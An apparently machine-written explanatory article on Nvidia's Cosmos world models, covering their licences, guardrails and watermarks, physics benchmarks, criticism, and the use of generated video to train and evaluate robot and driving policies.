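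Refusals could also distort a test set. If a developer requests 10,000 traffic scenes and the filters reject most of the serious crashes, the remaining scenes will make the roads look safer than the developer intended. This is easy to miss on Nvidia's hosted service for Cosmos 3, which can return the same error code for a safety refusal as for a badly formed request. The developer has to read the error messages to find out which scenes are missing and why.

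Under the January 2025 licence, a developer whose collision scenes were blocked by the guardrails could ask Nvidia for a custom licence. The October version might also allow filters that accept accidents but still block, for example, sexual content, if those filters counted as "substantially similar". Nvidia has published no guidance on whether they would.

### Watermarks

A watermark lets software identify a video as AI-generated. At the 2025 launch, Nvidia promised invisible watermarks for videos made on its hosted service, where the models run on Nvidia's computers. The promise did not cover videos made with downloaded models. Nvidia later wrote in its safety documentation that watermarking is typically the responsibility of users who download a model, and encouraged them to add watermarks with open-source software.

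The same division applies to Cosmos 3. According to Nvidia's *cosmos3-nano*, the page for the hosted version, every image and video from the service carries a watermark made with Google's SynthID, and users can't turn it off. Editing or recompressing a video may make the watermark harder to detect. The robot actions that Cosmos 3 generates are lists of numbers and carry no visual watermark. Nvidia doesn't list watermarking among the safety features that come with the downloadable models.

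The hosted service also has controls that Nvidia can't apply to a model on someone else's machine. It screens all uploaded images and video for child sexual abuse material, and refuses the request if it can't complete the screening. Nvidia's safety documentation lists identity checks, monitoring for suspicious use, limits on the number of requests and human review of flagged accounts.

### Which rules apply to Cosmos 3?

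Nvidia's pages give different licences for Cosmos 3. The safety text in Nvidia's *cosmos3-nano-reasoner* cites the older Open Model License, including its clause on guardrails. But the model card for the same model lists OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation licence. The model card for the downloadable Cosmos 3 and Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), an August 2026 summary of the product line, also list OpenMDW-1.1.

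OpenMDW-1.1 is almost certainly the correct licence. Nvidia appears to have copied the safety text from Transfer 2.5 without updating it, because the wording is the same and still describes the training data of the first Cosmos models, about 100 million clips. Dolan also lists Cosmos among the model families for which Nvidia has adopted the new licence.

OpenMDW-1.1 is much shorter and allows users to deal in the model "without restriction". Anyone who redistributes it must keep the licence text and any copyright or origin notices. The licence sets no conditions on the output, so a carmaker that trains a detector on Cosmos 3 videos no longer has to credit Nvidia. The ethics terms and the clause on guardrails are gone. Users still lose their rights if they sue claiming that the model infringes a copyright or patent, except in response to a similar suit against them.

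The new licence also makes users solely responsible for clearing any rights that others hold in the model. That could matter if a court rules against Nvidia over its training data. In Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Releases OpenMDW 1.1*, Nvidia vice president Kari Briski gave simplicity and consistency as the reasons for the change.

The Linux Foundation submitted OpenMDW-1.1 to the Open Source Initiative for approval on 13 August 2026. Even if approved, the licence would not require Nvidia to release its training data. Replying to the submission in *For Approval*, Chestek (2026) noted that a publisher could choose to offer only the model. A May 2026 survey by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk, reported in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, found that none of the 40 non-closed models he looked at qualified as open-source AI. Cosmos 3 came out at the end of that month,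 and part of its training data is private. "Open-weight" is still the best description of it, although users now have far more freedom with the weights.

The guardrail is still part of the software and is on by default. For Cosmos 3, Nvidia lists a different language model, Qwen3Guard, as the text classifier, alongside the blocklist, the frame classifier and face blurring. *Cosmos3-Nano*, a guide to running the model with the server software vLLM-Omni, says that the filters are a separate download under the older Nvidia licence. The filters' download page has the strict January 2025 version of that licence.

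A developer can therefore be bound by both licences, OpenMDW-1.1 for Cosmos 3 and the older one for its filters. The older licence prohibits tampering with guardrails "contained in the Model", which here means the filter package. On a plain reading, neither licence requires anyone to run Cosmos 3 with those filters. Nvidia also offers Cosmos 3 as a ready-made software package called a NIM container, which has its own terms.

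## How realistic and reliable are the generated videos?

The guardrails don't check physics, so developers need other evidence that a Cosmos video is accurate. Nvidia published its first tests in January 2025, in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*. The models were good at keeping the geometry of a still scene consistent and much worse at predicting how objects move.

### A still room

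For the still scenes, Nvidia took 500 clips from RealEstate10K, a collection of videos filmed by a camera moving through homes. Nothing else moves, so the walls and furniture in a generated version should keep their shape and position. Software matched points between pairs of frames. In a rigid 3D scene, a point in one frame can appear only along a certain line in the other, and the Sampson error measures roughly how far the matched point is from that line. Nvidia also counted how often standard software could work out the camera's path from the video.

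The two diffusion models had Sampson errors of 0.36 and 0.47 pixels, compared with 0.84 for an older video generator, VideoLDM, and 0.43 for the real clips. The software recovered the camera's path in 63% and 68% of their videos, but in only 56% of the real ones. Real scenes are fully three-dimensional, so the diffusion models' higher rates are probably due to generated video being cleaner and smoother, which makes points easier to match. The rates for the autoregressive models were only 36% and 27%.

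In another check, a video was less likely to score well just by being smooth. Nvidia reconstructed each scene in 3D from most of the frames, then used the reconstruction to predict the frames it had held back. The real videos scored better than those from every Cosmos model.

### Falling blocks and dominoes

To test motion, Nvidia built eight kinds of scene in a physics simulator: falling objects, a slope, a U-shaped slope, a stable stack, an unstable stack, dominoes, a seesaw and a spinning top. It rendered 800 videos of them. Each Cosmos model received the first frame or the first nine frames of a video and generated what came next, and Nvidia compared the result with the simulator's version.

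The most telling measure is the overlap between an object's outline in the two videos, which Nvidia calculated as the area the outlines share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. If a square keeps its size but ends up out of place by a fraction $s$ of its width, the score is

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

so a score of 0.6 corresponds to an error of a quarter of the square's width, and 0.33 to half.

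| Model | Overlap, one frame given | Overlap, nine frames given |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 7 billion parameters | 0.332 | 0.592 |
| Diffusion, 14 billion | 0.338 | 0.598 |
| Autoregressive, 4 billion | 0.394 | 0.481 |
| Autoregressive, 5 billion | 0.376 | 0.481 |
| Autoregressive, 12 billion | 0.395 | 0.487 |
| Autoregressive, 13 billion | 0.397 | 0.482 |

Even the best of these scores is poor for robotics. If a robot reached for a ten-centimetre box at the position shown in the video, it would miss by about 2.5 centimetres. The test also covered only 33 frames.

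The test is a little harsh. A single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, which is why nine frames helped so much. An unstable stack can also topple in several plausible ways, but a video scores well only if it matches the one the simulator produced. The choice of metric doesn't explain every failure, though. Nvidia's researchers also saw objects vanish, appear from nowhere, change shape and defy gravity, and they wrote that users could still easily generate videos that broke the laws of physics.

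Larger models produced sharper pictures but weren't better at physics. Increasing the diffusion model from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised the overlap by 0.006. Size did reduce one fault of the autoregressive models, in which objects rose into view from below. Given a single starting frame, the smallest model did this in 15 of 100 test videos and the 12-billion-parameter model in two. Given nine frames, every model did it in 2% of videos or fewer.

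### What users and critics made of it

Early users mostly talked about data. Agility Robotics welcomed the chance to train its robots without as much expensive real-world recording. Hillbot, a robotics start-up, was using Cosmos to generate terabytes of 3D environments, according to Nvidia's post on the launch. The self-driving company Wayve was still evaluating it. These companies had reasons to want Cosmos to work, and none had yet published measurements of how it affected the performance of a robot or a car.

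Critics doubted the approach of learning physics from video, as The Decoder's *Nvidia's new Cosmos world models aim to understand physics through video* reported. Their best experimental evidence came from *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, published in November 2024 by Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance Research and Tsinghua University. The researchers trained video models from scratch on simple 2D simulations in which balls rolled at constant speed, collided or flew in an arc. Because they had set the laws of motion themselves, they could measure exactly how far each generated ball departed from those laws.

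The models were almost perfect on speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos. Outside that range the errors were far larger, and neither more data nor a larger model fixed them. When the researchers left out a middle range of training speeds, a ball that started at one of the missing speeds tended to drift towards a speed on either side of the gap. The models seemed to copy the nearest example instead of applying a rule. They also matched examples by colour before shape, so an object could change shape mid-video to look like others of its colour.

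The models did better with new combinations of familiar things. In a further test with several interacting objects, the share of visibly abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10% as the researchers raised the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60. Lebaredian's example of a child running into a snowy street may therefore come out well even if no training video shows both, as long as the data contains plenty of children and plenty of snow. A car skidding faster than any in the training videos is less likely to come out well.

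Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to predicting pixels at all because much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant to the task. When a car passes a tree, no model can predict how each leaf will flutter, and the car's software doesn't need that information. A video generator still has to draw every leaf, so it uses much of its capacity on useless detail. LeCun prefers models that convert each frame into an abstract summary and predict only the next summary, which can leave out the leaves but include a child at the kerb.

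Meta compared the two approaches on real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2*, published in June 2025. Each model chose the arm's movements by predicting the results of many possible actions. Choosing one action took about four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with Meta's model. The arm reached a target position in 80% of trials with Cosmos and in all of them with Meta's model. With Cosmos, it never picked up an object and put it down elsewhere. Meta was testing its own model and ran few trials per task. The researchers also limited Cosmos to fewer possible actions because it was so slow, though slowness is itself part of LeCun's complaint.

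Neither objection rules out Cosmos as a source of training data. A model used to train a warehouse robot only has to be right about boxes, shelves and forklifts at ordinary speeds, which doesn't require it to have learned Newton's laws in general. Post-training on the robot's own recordings brings those conditions inside the range where Kang and colleagues found video models accurate. Slow generation also matters less for training data, because the video doesn't have to be ready before the robot's next move. The argument for post-training is weakest for edge cases, which are by definition rare in the recordings.

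### Scores since the launch

The pictures have improved a great deal. Nvidia's *Cosmos-Predict2.5* compared its driving model with the one from January 2025 on 1,000 recorded drives, using the Fréchet video distance, which measures how closely a set of generated videos resembles a set of real ones in overall statistics. The score fell from 63.7 to 23.1, where lower is better. Nvidia also said that the geometry, over time and between cameras, was competitive with real video. But a set of clips can have realistic statistics even if the car in one of them stops ten metres too soon.

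Video models generally did less well in outside tests from 2025. *VideoPhy-2*, a benchmark that researchers from UCLA and Google published that March, tested the first Cosmos alongside other models. On its hard prompts, the best model, which wasn't Cosmos, produced a video that both matched the prompt and obeyed everyday physics only 22% of the time.

*Cosmos 3* gives much more recent results. For video made from text, the Super model scored 80.0 and the smaller Nano 79.4, against 79.1 for Google's Veo 3.1 and 78.0 for the open-weight Wan2.2. For video that starts from an image, all four scored between 81.3 and 82.8. The Cosmos models' leads on these tasks were small. Their lead was wider at predicting video from a robot's actions, which is closer to what a world model is for. After post-training, Super scored 26.0 and Nano 25.5, against 23.0 for Ctrl-World, a specialised robot model.

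When Cosmos 3 launched, Axios described Super as the version for tasks that need high physics accuracy. Super has four times as many parameters as Nano but beats it by less than a point on all three measures. None of them isolates physics, so Super may have a larger advantage there, but the pattern is similar to the one in 2025. The Physics-IQ benchmark would be a better guide because it compares generated videos with films of real physical experiments. An AI-generated summary on Nvidia's developer site ranks Cosmos 3 first on Physics-IQ but gives no score. That ranking, if correct, would show that Cosmos 3 is better than its rivals but not how often it is right.

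### Training data, rankings and safety tests

How accurate the videos need to be depends on how developers use them. Errors matter least when a developer uses the videos to add variety to training data, because a faulty clip is one example among many. The developer can also mix generated clips with real ones or throw out the worst.

In *DreamGen*, published in May 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a humanoid robot on generated video, using video models of the same kind as Cosmos. Their real recordings showed the robot only picking things up and putting them down. A video model generated clips of it doing other things, such as pouring and folding, and a separate model inferred the actions that would have produced each clip. Training on these clips and actions raised the robot's average success rate at new behaviours from 11% to 43% in a familiar room, and from zero to 29% in unfamiliar ones.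 These are large gains on real hardware, although the robot still failed more often than not.

Later results are higher, but they test something slightly different. In November 2026 Docca reported on GR00T 2, a robot-control model that Nvidia built on Cosmos. It succeeded 71% of the time on average when given one demonstration of each of 50 tasks, and 95% when given five. With no task-specific demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, a generous standard because a single success counts regardless of how many attempts fail. In *Cosmos 3*, a version of Nano that Nvidia adapted to control a robot arm scored 39.7, against 28.1 for π0.5, a well-known robot model from Physical Intelligence. These results are good evidence that learning to predict video helps a model control a robot. They don't show that the generated videos are accurate, because GR00T 2 also learned from robot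 data and 100,000 hours of first-person video.

Videos have to meet a higher standard when developers use them to rank policies. A developer with ten candidate policies could run them all in a world model and test only the best two on a real robot, which Nvidia proposed in its launch paper as a way to save time. The success rates in the videos can be inaccurate as long as they put the policies in the right order. If two policies succeed 80% and 60% of the time in reality but 50% and 35% in generated video, the developer still picks the right one. The ranking can be wrong, however, if the model's errors favour one policy over another. Suppose that most training videos of grasping show a successful grasp. The model may then keep a cup in the robot's hand even when the grip is too loose, making a policy that often grips too loosely look as good as one that grips firmly.

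In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Google DeepMind tested whether its own video model could rank versions of a robot policy. It ran eight versions on five tasks in generated video and checked the results with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The video model predicted fairly well which versions would do better, including in unfamiliar conditions. This supports the launch paper's proposal, at least for a model that its developers have carefully adapted to one type of robot.

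Certifying that a system is safe is far more demanding, because the failures that matter are rare. Suppose a carmaker wants 95% confidence that its car hits the child in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no collisions in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, and this falls to 5% when

$$n\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

For $p$ = 1/10,000, the car has to pass 30,000 tests without a collision. Suppose that 1% of the generated clips contain a serious fault, about the rate at which objects rose from below in Nvidia's better 2025 results. Then 300 clips would be faulty, while a car that fails once in 10,000 encounters would fail in only three. Engineers could review every clip in which the car hit something and discard false alarms, but they are much less likely to review the tens of thousands it passed, where a child may have faded from view before the car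 arrived.

Axios reported Nvidia's claim that Cosmos 3 can generate rare or dangerous events, such as robot collisions. This is useful for finding weaknesses, because a developer can confirm any failure by other means. A clean record in generated video could count as proof of safety only if the video's error rate for such scenes had been measured and was well below the failure rate in question.

### How small errors grow

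A policy test also has to run longer than most of the videos above. The model generates a short stretch of video, the policy responds to it, and the model generates the next stretch from the response and its own earlier output. Any mistake in one stretch therefore becomes part of the input for the next.

If each stretch adds a new error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $a$, the total after $n$ stretches is

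$$e_n=\varepsilon\,\frac{a^n-1}{a-1}$$

or simply $n\varepsilon$ when $a=1$. One of Nvidia's late-2026 robot models, Sim-Bimanual, generates eight frames at a time, so a minute of video at 30 frames a second takes 225 stretches. Imagine that each one shifts a cup by half a millimetre in the same direction, too little for anyone to notice. After a minute the cup is 11 centimetres out of place. If existing errors also grow by 2% per stretch, the formula gives more than two metres, and in practice the scene would have fallen apart long before. O’Shei describes how an intended grip can dissolve into visual noise in this way.

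The policy can make things worse when it reacts to the misplaced cup. It may make a movement unlike any in the model's training data, and the model then has to predict the result. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues warn visitors to their learned robot simulator that if they push the arms into positions the training data doesn't cover, "the cloth will look strange".

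Nvidia has reduced the drift. In tests for *Cosmos-Transfer2.5*, quality fell much less over long videos than with the previous version, even though the new model had 2 billion parameters and the old one 7 billion. The interactive models that Joshi announced were trained on their own output to limit drift further.

### Speed against quality

*NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Nvidia's technical report, compares those models with the ordinary Cosmos 3 generator, which works on a whole clip at once, so later frames influence earlier ones. In Nvidia's comparison, the ordinary generator produced blocks of about 120 frames, with 50 noise-removal steps for each block. A policy can't turn the wheel partway through a block. The three interactive models generate only 4, 8 or 12 frames at a time, using only past frames. A fourth, Transfer-Auto,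 still generates whole clips and is for producing driving data offline.

Sim-Bimanual generates 48 frames a second on one of Nvidia's GB300 processors, faster than a camera that records 30 frames a second. The driving model, Sim-Auto, can generate lidar readings as well as camera views, while the 2025 driving model couldn't generate lidar. But on one processor, Sim-Auto runs in real time only when it generates a single camera view. With seven cameras and lidar, it generates 16.7 frames a second on 16 GB200 processors, so a minute of driving takes nearly two minutes to generate.

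Sim-Auto is faster than Transfer-Auto, but Park reports that it does worse on measures of image, video and lidar quality. It also does worse than a previous-generation baseline on video quality and agreement between cameras. According to Nvidia's technical report, separate tests are needed to determine whether the interactive models are good enough to train and evaluate policies.

### Leaving contact to the simulator

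Sim-Transfer avoids much of the drift because a physics simulator handles motion and contact. The simulator renders a plain guide video that can show depth, the area each object covers, outlines or a blurred picture. Sim-Transfer turns this video and a text prompt into realistic camera images, four frames at a time, and the policy responds to those images.

The simulator now sets the cup's position at every step. If Sim-Transfer draws the cup slightly too far to the left, the next guide video still has it in the right place, so the mistake can't accumulate in the physics. The developer also regains the friction setting and exact labels, which purely generated video lacks. O'Shei considers this far more reliable for validating robot policies than hoping that a network has memorised inertia, and the way errors compound in purely generated video supports his view.

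Some errors remain. The simulator can have the wrong friction or stiffness. The policy receives only the generated picture, so a badly drawn cup can make it reach for the wrong place even when the cup's position in the simulator is correct. The choice of guide also matters, since outlines alone don't give the distance to an object. Sim-Transfer runs at about 16 frames a second on one GB200, roughly half the frame rate of a typical camera.

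Nvidia's partners already divide the work in a similar way when they train robots for delicate jobs. Docca describes how the company MicroAGI teaches a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables. MicroAGI starts with GR00T 2, a model that has already learned from video, and then has the arm practise in a simulator whose physics engine, Newton, computes how cables bend.
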